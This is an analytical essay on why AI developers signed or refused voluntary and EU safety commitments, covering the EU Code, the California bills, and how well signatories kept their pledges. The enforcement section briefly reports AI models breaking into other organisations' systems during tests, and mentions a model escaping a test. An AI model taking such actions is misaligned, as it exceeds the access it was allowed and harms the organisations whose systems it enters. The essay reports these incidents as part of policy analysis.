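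## What companies did when the EU Code of Practice gave signing legal weight

AI developers faced a harder choice with the EU Code of Practice than with the White House and Seoul pledges. The Code's terms were more detailed, a regulator would check whether signatories followed them, and signing brought a legal benefit. Ten of the main developers had signed both earlier pledges. Seven of those ten signed the whole Code, Meta refused to sign, and Inflection and Nvidia are not on the list of signatories.

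Comparing one company's decisions across pledges rules out many differences between companies, such as size or line of business, as explanations. But the pledges differed in more than legal force. The Code also covers copyright, which the earlier pledges did not, and politics had changed in the two years since the first White House signing. A company that accepted the earlier pledges and refused this one may have objected to the Code's legal force or to its new commitments.

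### How the Code changes the decision

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

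The Code's three chapters turn these duties into specific steps. Under the transparency chapter, signatories record information about training data, licences, energy and computing power (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, authorities have to request the information meant for them and give a legal basis for the request. The copyright terms include not training on pirated material and respecting creators' requests to leave their work out (ITPro, *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*). Under the safety and security chapter, companies send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model it covers.

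A company that refuses to sign the Code must therefore still meet the Act's obligations. The European Commission has a channel for non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. The decision rule then compares complying through the Code with complying another way, so C is only the difference in cost between the two and V is only the difference in safety.

Suppose complying through the Code would cost a company $20 million, while following its own reading of the Act would cost $17 million, plus $5 million to justify that reading and answer extra questions. Signing would save the company $2 million, so it would sign even if it placed no value on safety. If following its own reading cost $12 million plus the same $5 million, refusing would save it $3 million. A company that cared a great deal about safety might also refuse if it thought its own measures worked just as well.

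The legal benefit, L, includes more than easier paperwork. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that it may reduce a company's fine if the company has carried out commitments under the Code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code.

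However, signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Under the guidelines, a company that meets harmonised standards, the official technical standards that should eventually replace the Code, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Following the Code does not create that presumption.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" when he announced Meta's decision, Kroet reported. He complained of legal uncertainties for developers and accused the EU of overreach. The Commission disputes the accusation of overreach because it maintains that the Code adds nothing to the Act.

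Outside lawyers gave Kaplan some support. *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, from the news service Digital Watch, reports that the law firm William Fry thought the final text left key questions unanswered and imposed stricter copyright rules. But the firm also thought the Code created uncertainty for companies that didn't sign. If so, Meta exchanged one kind of legal uncertainty for another, and uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it refused to sign.

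Copyright may have been a stronger reason, but it can't explain why Meta rejected all three chapters of the Code. By July 2025, authors were suing Meta in California over its use of pirated books to train its models, and they could have quoted a promise not to use such material. But authors were also suing Anthropic over pirated books, and Anthropic signed the whole Code. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), Meta refused even after the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, including the one on copyright.

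Another possible reason is that Meta released its main models, the Llama family, for anyone to download. Once people have their own copies, a developer can't easily monitor how they use a model or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The Act exempts genuinely open models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The safety chapter might therefore have been unusually hard for Meta to comply with. But much of that burden came from the Act itself, so by refusing the Code, Meta could avoid only the part it thought the Act didn't require.

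Meta's later releases offer a partial test. Its first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed, so outsiders could not download the weights. In October, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) described a smaller open model and a closed flagship. Later that month, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

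If Meta had refused to sign mainly because it released its flagship models openly, it would have had much less reason to stay out after it stopped doing so. The Code has no signing deadline, yet Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Meta still releases some models openly and may not want to reverse a public refusal. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it signed all three chapters.

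Meta may instead have wanted to remain free to argue in court that the Act requires less than the Code. MLex reports that the Commission sees the Code as the benchmark for demonstrating compliance. That argument would be more awkward for a company that had signed the Code, and Kaplan's complaint about overreach is the beginning of it. This explanation fits a complete refusal better than the copyright or open-model explanations because it applies to every chapter. But Meta has not said this was its plan, and outsiders can't test the idea until the company contests a decision under the Act.

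A year later, Meta did sign the code on labelling AI-generated content, which supports the same law. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes a legal arrangement much like the one Meta had refused, in which signatories can show compliance more easily and companies that stay out may face greater scrutiny.

In the company post *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Meta's European policy chief, Reinisch (2026), connected the decision to sign to a labelling approach Meta had announced in February 2024. He also warned against overwhelming people with different labels and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the approach practical. So Meta signed a code that matched its existing work, although it refused another European code that it thought went too far.

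These two decisions support the view that companies sign commitments to do what they already do, and weaken the idea that Meta rejects European codes on principle. They are weaker evidence of how much companies care about severe risks, since a company can care about labelling images without caring much about biological weapons, or the other way round.

Meta's acceptance of the White House and Seoul pledges also looks less informative after it refused to sign the Code. No regulator could enforce those pledges, so a company seeking a good reputation would have accepted them. But the Act already gave safety promises legal force, and Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025, so its refusal does not necessarily mean that it rejected such promises once they had legal force.

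Meta's refusal should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of its concern for safety only a little. If companies indifferent to safety are 1.2 times as likely to refuse the Code as safety-minded ones, an outsider who saw a 50 per cent chance that Meta was safety-minded should lower it to about 45 per cent. A larger drop would require some reason to think that a safety-minded company in Meta's legal position would almost certainly have signed.

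### xAI's partial signature

xAI accepted the safety and security chapter and opted out of the other two. The company said at the time that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms were overreach.

xAI's choice to sign the chapter about severe risks does not by itself show concern for safety, because a company with no such concern could have made the same choice. The chapter probably involves more work than the others for an advanced developer, but Article 55 already required most of that work. Signing gave xAI an accepted way to prove it had done the work, and possibly a lower fine if something went wrong. xAI had also published a draft safety framework in February 2025, so part of the chapter was not new to it.

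The opt-out reveals more about the drawbacks xAI saw in signing. The company gave up an easier way to show compliance on transparency and copyright, so it must have thought the drawbacks of signing those chapters outweighed the benefits. Reputation also explains this choice less well than it does the earlier pledges, since a company that wanted only public credit would probably have signed every chapter.

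xAI's decision also makes Meta's harder to explain. Both companies objected to overreach, and both could have signed the safety chapter alone, but only xAI did. Meta may have cared less about safety, expected higher costs from its open models, or wanted to avoid endorsing any of the Code. Their signing decisions alone can't separate these possibilities.

### Google's reluctant signature

Google signed all three chapters. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the decision at the end of July 2025, days before the Act's duties began to apply. But he warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

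The decision supports the regulatory explanation. Google disliked the terms but still thought it was better off signing, which suggests it valued predictable treatment by the AI Office. It may also have hoped to influence how the Office would apply the text. But complaining publicly carries little risk, so Google may have exaggerated its dislike to bargain for gentler enforcement.

Two other reasons could explain why Google signed. It may have wanted to protect its reputation by not becoming the second large developer to refuse, after Meta. It may also have cared about severe risks, since Walker's main objections were not about testing models for them. Google had its own safety framework before the Seoul summit, so accepting a chapter built around such a framework reveals little about how much more it would do.

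### Signatories with little at stake

Thirteen of the 21 full signatories are not among the main developers. They include Germany's Aleph Alpha, France's Pleias and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. Many of the thirteen probably have no model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The presumption applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

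A company that has no model with systemic risk can sign the safety chapter without taking on extra work. The European Commission lets such companies sign even if they don't intend to build such a model, but expects them to specify which of their other models they will put under the chapter's measures. Only a company that names a model takes on work that the law doesn't require, and that would be better evidence of concern for safety than Google's or xAI's signature. The public list of signatories doesn't identify which companies named a model, so these signatures can't show that small companies care more about safety than Meta does.

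The eight companies that disappeared from the list between April and September 2026 were also all small: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta is the only new name. The European Commission gives no reason for the changes.

The companies may have closed, withdrawn (which they can do at any time), or turned out not to provide general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine companies in the same period, on 2 August 2026, so some may have left for fear of enforcement. But leaving would not have protected a company that still provided a model, because the Act would still apply to it.

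No Chinese developer is on the list. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek had accepted similar promises in China, but none of them signed the Code, and neither did Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The Commission sent requests for information to unnamed Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so some evidently fall within its reach. The Chinese developers may not have signed because they do little business in Europe, are reluctant to open their records to a foreign regulator, or dislike the terms. None of them has explained its decision as publicly as Meta.

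### What enforcement has meant so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

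Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The maximum fine for ignoring such a request or giving misleading answers is the same as for breaching the Act's other duties.

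The Commission had warned that non-signatories might receive more requests than signatories. It has not named the recipients of the August letters, so outsiders can't check whether non-signatories received more. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. On that account, talking to the regulator mattered more than signing in avoiding a request. Signatories may still have benefited indirectly if they were more likely to be in those talks.

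Signing has not protected companies from questions after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies further questions in early November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

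The companies may also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to models in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If a court took the narrower view, refusing to sign the Code might prove more valuable than it seemed in 2025, because a company that refused would have made no promise under the Code that went further than the law.

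Even so, the Code has become difficult for non-signatories to avoid. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the Office judges Meta against the Code it refused to sign, Meta gains less by refusing and may have to defend every difference between its practices and the Code.

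As of late November 2026, the Commission was still collecting information from companies, and the Code's legal weight had consisted mostly of letters and the threat of fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to use model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims itself, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.

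### Meta and the signatories compared

If the Code made companies behave more safely, signatories should comply with the Act better than Meta does. There is too little evidence to tell whether they do. Like other non-signatories, Meta has to report its measures to the AI Office, but the Commission keeps business secrets in these reports confidential. Outsiders can read what companies choose to publish, which may differ a lot from what they tell the regulator.

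Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had already published detailed templates. By then, signing had apparently not led the large developers to disclose much, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for falling short.

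OpenAI later published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. Daws (2026) reported on it in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, two days before the Commission's power to issue fines took effect. The timing suggests that enforcement gave OpenAI a reason to explain its practices. OpenAI was describing its own work, so the account can't establish that it complies better than Meta.

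The hacking incidents of 2026 don't show a clear difference between the signatories and Meta either. Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved. The Commission has publicly confirmed its November questions only for the two signatories, but this doesn't show that Meta behaved better, because the incidents may have differed in severity and the Commission may have questioned Meta without announcing it.

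## What signatories did when the threat of regulation rose and fell

When companies decided whether to sign the EU Code, the law behind it already existed. In the United States, regulation became more likely and then less likely. California's legislature passed a strict AI bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and in January 2025 a new president revoked the main federal order on AI. If companies had signed pledges to prevent regulation, we would expect them to have cited the pledges when opposing new bills and neglected them once the threat passed.

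### The bill that would have turned promises into law

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 and presented it as the next step after the White House commitments. In a letter quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, he wrote that AI companies had already agreed to take safety measures and that his bill would make such measures "a matter of law".

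The bill would also have gone much further than the companies' pledges. According to an analysis for a committee of the California Assembly, it covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used roughly ten times as much computing power as any then in existence. Developers would have had to assess their models' risks, as they had promised to do. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, whereas at Seoul companies had promised only to hold back models that they themselves judged too dangerous. It would have required outside audits from 2028. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system, and the attorney general could have taken companies to court.

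Large technology companies mostly resisted the bill. In the summer of 2024, Transformer reported that none had publicly supported it, and that an official analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns".

In a five-page letter in June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and unrealistic obligations on developers of open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required. Yet a month earlier, at Seoul, Meta had promised to assess its models for severe risks and set thresholds. The two positions are compatible because the Seoul text let Meta choose its own tests, whereas under the bill a court might have found those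 tests inadequate.

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Wiener and Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The table lists their positions and those of four other signatories.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, in a letter of August 2024 | National security is a federal matter; state laws would slow innovation and drive talent away |
| Anthropic | Cautious support, in a letter of August 2024, after requesting changes in July | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs; Congress may not act in time |
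| Google | Opposed unless amended; also sent a letter | Would make California a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | Concerns, in a letter of June 2024 | No accepted tests; burdens on open models |
| Microsoft | Sent a letter; lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did | Not given in LAist's report of the letter |
| xAI | Personal support from its chief executive, Elon Musk, in August 2024 | AI is a potential risk to the public |

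Google's reason comes from LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024), although ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta. Musk stated his support in a post on his social network, quoted by Fortune (2024), calling the decision a "tough call". The post is weaker evidence of xAI's position than a company letter would be.

### Why a company might keep its promises and still oppose the bill

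OpenAI's letter comes closest to what the pre-emption view predicts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, listed the White House commitments among the existing federal efforts that he thought made Washington the right place to regulate advanced AI. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". Kwon also made them sound more official than they were by describing them as part of Biden's executive order, which was issued three months after OpenAI signed them.

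Still, the letter only shows how OpenAI used its signature a year later, and the company may have signed for other reasons. Kwon wanted federal regulation instead of "a patchwork of state laws", and did not claim that voluntary promises were enough. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear threats. A company that sells the same model in every state also has a reason to prefer one set of rules.

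It is harder to tell how much federal regulation OpenAI wanted. Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported, which he said would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train workers. None of that would require OpenAI to test a model. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He told startup founders that he had no confidence in the federal government to act. If he was right, choosing federal law over the California bill meant having no law for the time being.

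Anthropic started from a similar premise but reached a different conclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he worried that Congress would not act soon enough. Anthropic (2024) expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within perhaps one to three years. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the same two pledges, and both had published safety frameworks before Seoul, so their signatures could not show how they differed, but their responses to a more demanding proposal could.

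Liability was another reason to oppose the bill. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on the tests it has promised, and a law then requires the same tests but also lets victims sue if the model contributes to a disaster. If the developer sees a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $2 billion, the law adds $20 million to its expected annual costs. The developer could be sincere about testing and still oppose the bill. In an industry coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, complained of "Untenable Liability Risks on Developers" even after Wiener had softened the text. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought companies were unused to being responsible for their products. "Liability is alien to tech", he told LAist.

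Anthropic had also asked for a weaker bill before supporting it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, the requirement that cloud companies identify large customers, and penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk. Wiener accepted some of these changes in mid-August. He dropped the planned division, removed the penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard for developers, as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) explained. Amodei judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal.

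The provisions Anthropic wanted to keep are more informative. Amodei praised the bill for requiring every large developer to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. He said some companies still had no plan and "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about theirs. Anthropic already had a plan, so this requirement would have been a smaller burden for it than for its competitors. But he also welcomed the bill's link between a company's liability and the quality of its plan, and liability would have been a new risk for Anthropic too. His support for that link is better evidence of Anthropic's concern for safety than its signatures on the pledges, though he called the burden "feasible" and never claimed it would be large.

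Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody learned how the companies would have behaved under it.

### A milder bill in 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much closer to the pledges. It required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The main duties applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million a year. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) describes the bill's approach as "transparency-focused" and narrower than that of SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and blocked the release of dangerous models.

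The bill's sponsors argued that it required very little compared with what companies were "already voluntarily doing". The fines were also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines of 3 per cent.

Eight business groups opposed SB 53 as of 9 September 2025, including CCIA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, all of which had also opposed SB 1047. By then legislators had amended SB 53, partly to address complaints like theirs, according to the California Assembly. The groups' opposition suggests that liability and audits were not the industry's only objections to SB 1047, since SB 53 should otherwise have met little resistance. They may have objected to any state regulation, or to the risk that a light law would become a heavier one. In either case, they opposed a bill that would turn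 promises some of their members had already made into legal duties.

That doesn't mean each member agreed, since companies don't necessarily support every position their trade groups take, as Transformer noted of SB 1047. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents included no major AI developer, but they were not a full record of company opinion, because Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 53 the day before the committee's cut-off date. A company can also use a trade group to oppose a bill without being seen to contradict its own pledge, which is a reason to give more weight to signed letters than to silence.

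Newsom signed SB 53 later that month. New York then adopted the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. For companies covered by these laws, the central Seoul promise was no longer entirely voluntary.

### After Trump revoked the federal order

In Washington, by contrast, the threat of regulation had fallen. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the companies' commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's copy of the fact sheet. Companies that signed then had good reason to think binding rules might follow. But Congress passed no general law on advanced AI, and on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

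The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump had removed regulation instead of adding it, so the commitments were still in effect.

Anthropic nevertheless removed its list of these commitments from its website in March 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the missing promises included sharing information about risks and researching bias, and that Anthropic seemed to have removed them without notice. Anthropic left up a separate Biden-era promise about AI-generated sexual images. The company later said it remained committed to the promises it had removed.

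A statement like that is easy to make, so Anthropic's practices are better evidence. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its safety work as including outside testing, private rewards for people who find faults, information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, and published reports on its models. All of these correspond to promises it had made at the White House. It linked them to the Seoul commitments and to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. It also named the US government's AI testing centre among the outside bodies it had worked with. The account is Anthropic's own and can't prove how well it did any of this, but nothing in it suggests that the company abandoned the work when it took down the list.

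This pattern fits the view that companies signed because they already did what was asked, but it also fits the view that they signed out of concern for safety. The missing list fits the view that they signed for their reputation. In 2023, appearing beside President Biden may have earned a company credit with officials and customers. By 2025, the same association could have hurt it with an administration that was dismantling his policies. The pledge's reputational value, R, may have fallen at the same time as its value in avoiding regulation, L. Even if Anthropic had stopped the work, outsiders could not have told which of these declines was the reason.

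A more serious flaw in the test is that only the threat of US federal regulation fell. The Seoul frameworks were due in February 2025, the duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply that August, and California was working on SB 53. A hypothetical developer might put the chance of a federal law at 20 per cent and its cost at $50 million, and the chance of new European and state rules at 90 per cent and their cost at $30 million. Its expected cost from regulation would be $37 million, and would still be $27 million if the federal threat disappeared. Much of the same safety work would prepare it for the remaining rules, so it might change very little even if regulation were all it cared about.

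A better test would be a company that sold only in the United States and expected no state to regulate it. No leading developer was in that position. Continued safety work after January 2025 is therefore only weak evidence against the regulatory view.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew in 2026

Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework and dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which criticizes the decision, says Anthropic removed a commitment "to never release catastrophically harmful AI". According to the newsletter, Anthropic argued largely that other companies would not stop, so keeping the stricter promise alone would make it fall behind without reducing the overall risk much.

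A receding threat of regulation doesn't explain this well. California's law had just taken effect, and the European Commission would gain the power to issue fines in August. Anthropic was under more binding rules than when it wrote its first framework in 2023. But it also stood to lose more by keeping its promise, since competitors were close behind and a pause could have lost it a great deal of business. The case resembles the developer that signs when a promise demands little and breaks it when the gain exceeds the penalty, except that Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly ignoring its policy.

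SB 53 may also have made firm promises less attractive. The law penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic's explanation, that it was responding to competition, also fits. A fine of at most $1 million per violation would matter little to a developer compared with delaying a model.

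Whether the decision is evidence against Anthropic's concern for safety depends on whether the company's argument is correct. Suppose a pause would cost it $5 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points because rivals would carry on. A company that valued avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion would put the benefit at $1 billion and would not pause. If a pause would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be $10 billion and the same company would pause. Outsiders can't observe these estimates, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the lower one. The Center for AI Safety adds that the argument is self-reinforcing, because each company that loosens its promises gives the others more reason to do the same.

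During the same weeks, Anthropic refused to drop a different restriction, a ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The US Department of War wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Trump announced on 27 February that the government would cancel Anthropic's contract, and on 5 March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

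No pledge required these two limits, and keeping them made Anthropic's relations with the government worse. A company that valued official goodwill above everything else would have dropped them, so Anthropic's refusal to do so is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply promises whatever those in power want. Reputation may still have been a motive, since the refusal may have won the company admirers among customers and recruits. Anthropic kept a limit it could enforce alone but gave up one whose value, it argued, depended on its rivals.

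### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law.

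*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reporting that the idea for the accord came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, then with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Administration officials and Huang reportedly helped shape the text. The accord has no penalties and no timeline, so a company that has not yet appointed an auditor has not missed a deadline.

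Meta had criticized SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU Code, both of which came with enforcement. It then drafted a pledge that includes outside audits but no enforcement. This fits the pre-emption view, though it also suggests that by 2026 Meta did not object to audits in principle. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. His statement is consistent with either preparing for regulation or hoping to postpone it.

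Developers may also have signed to protect their reputations. The accord includes a promise to prevent models from hacking into other systems, and after that year's incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, even a careful developer would want the public to see the whole industry responding.

Some signatories were asking for more than the accord provided. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed for government guardrails, while Trump favoured a light touch. A company can sign a voluntary pledge and still want a law, especially when no law is on offer. But calling for a law also has a low expected cost when the law is unlikely to pass. If a law would cost a company $50 million and the company's endorsement raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, the expected cost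 of endorsing it is $500,000. If the president opposes the law and the endorsement raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected cost is $5,000. Anthropic's support for SB 1047, days before the legislature's final vote, was therefore more informative than a general call for regulation in 2026.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them among several guests who did not sign, including the heads of AMD and Palantir, but does not report that anyone asked them to. The two companies may well have had the chance to sign, since Zuckerberg circulated a draft in advance and Huang sought support among the guests. That is an inference, so outsiders can't count the missing signatures as refusals.

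The two companies were probably not unwilling to sign pledges in general. Both had signed all three earlier pledges, including the EU Code, which asks for much more than the accord. Amazon had also signed a pledge on electricity costs at the White House in March 2026. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, was "proud" to have done so, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The companies may have wanted to consult their lawyers or boards first, disliked a text drafted by a competitor, or never been asked to sign.

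### Whether large companies want rules that burden their rivals

Some critics say large developers support regulation because it shields them from startups, which may not be able to afford the same lawyers and testing teams. When Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, many people suspected him of wanting rules that would protect OpenAI from competition, as Fortune (2024) recalled during the debate over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investment firms that both owned stakes in OpenAI, opposed that bill on similar grounds, arguing that it would help the market leaders keep others out.

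The companies' behaviour in California gives this claim little support. OpenAI, the supposed beneficiary, opposed SB 1047, and Google opposed it unless legislators amended it. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all startups. Opponents replied that startups would suffer indirectly, because Meta and others might stop releasing the open models that many startups build on. That worry is reasonable, but it can't explain why the companies that were supposed to gain from the bill fought it.

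The claim is more plausible for competition among the large developers. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million adds 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1 per cent to that of a $1 billion model. In August 2024 Anthropic already had a safety framework, while Meta, Amazon and xAI still had to write theirs, so Anthropic's support for a law requiring one could have reflected commercial interest as well as concern for safety. Musk's support is harder to explain this way because xAI would have had to write a framework, although it had already promised to do so at Seoul.

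Large companies can also gain an advantage without legislation. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House to settle how the government would deal with the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result. A startup could see that it was exempt from SB 1047 because the bill's threshold was published. It cannot check whether it is exempt from rules that its larger competitors have agreed with the government if it cannot read them, even if those rules are voluntary.

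## Whether signatories kept their promises, and whether signing changed what they did

If companies signed out of concern for safety, or because they already did what was asked, they should mostly have kept their promises. A good record therefore doesn't help tell these two explanations apart, though a poor one is evidence against both. It is also hard to tell what signing caused, because outsiders can see much of what signatories published afterward but not what they would have published if they hadn't signed.

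### What the White House signatories disclosed

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the promises' wording. The promise on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators, including whether the company protects children. The researchers searched documents that the sixteen companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

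OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent according to the main text of the version with appendices, which lists every company's score on every indicator. The abstracts of other versions give 52 or 54. Small differences, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, mean little because the two scorers at first disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

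The method gives a company zero on any promise for which it has published no evidence. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. This matters most for the promise to secure model weights, because a detailed public account of a company's defences might help a thief. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this promise. The average score for it is 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table.

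A zero on weight security is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Suppose 60 of every 100 companies with good security publish nothing about it, and 90 of every 100 with poor security do the same. An outsider who gave a company a 50 per cent chance of having good security should lower that to 40 per cent after finding nothing. Some signatories also had few weights to guard, because they largely use other companies' models, and Meta published the weights of its main models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures, so a company could evidently disclose something without revealing much.

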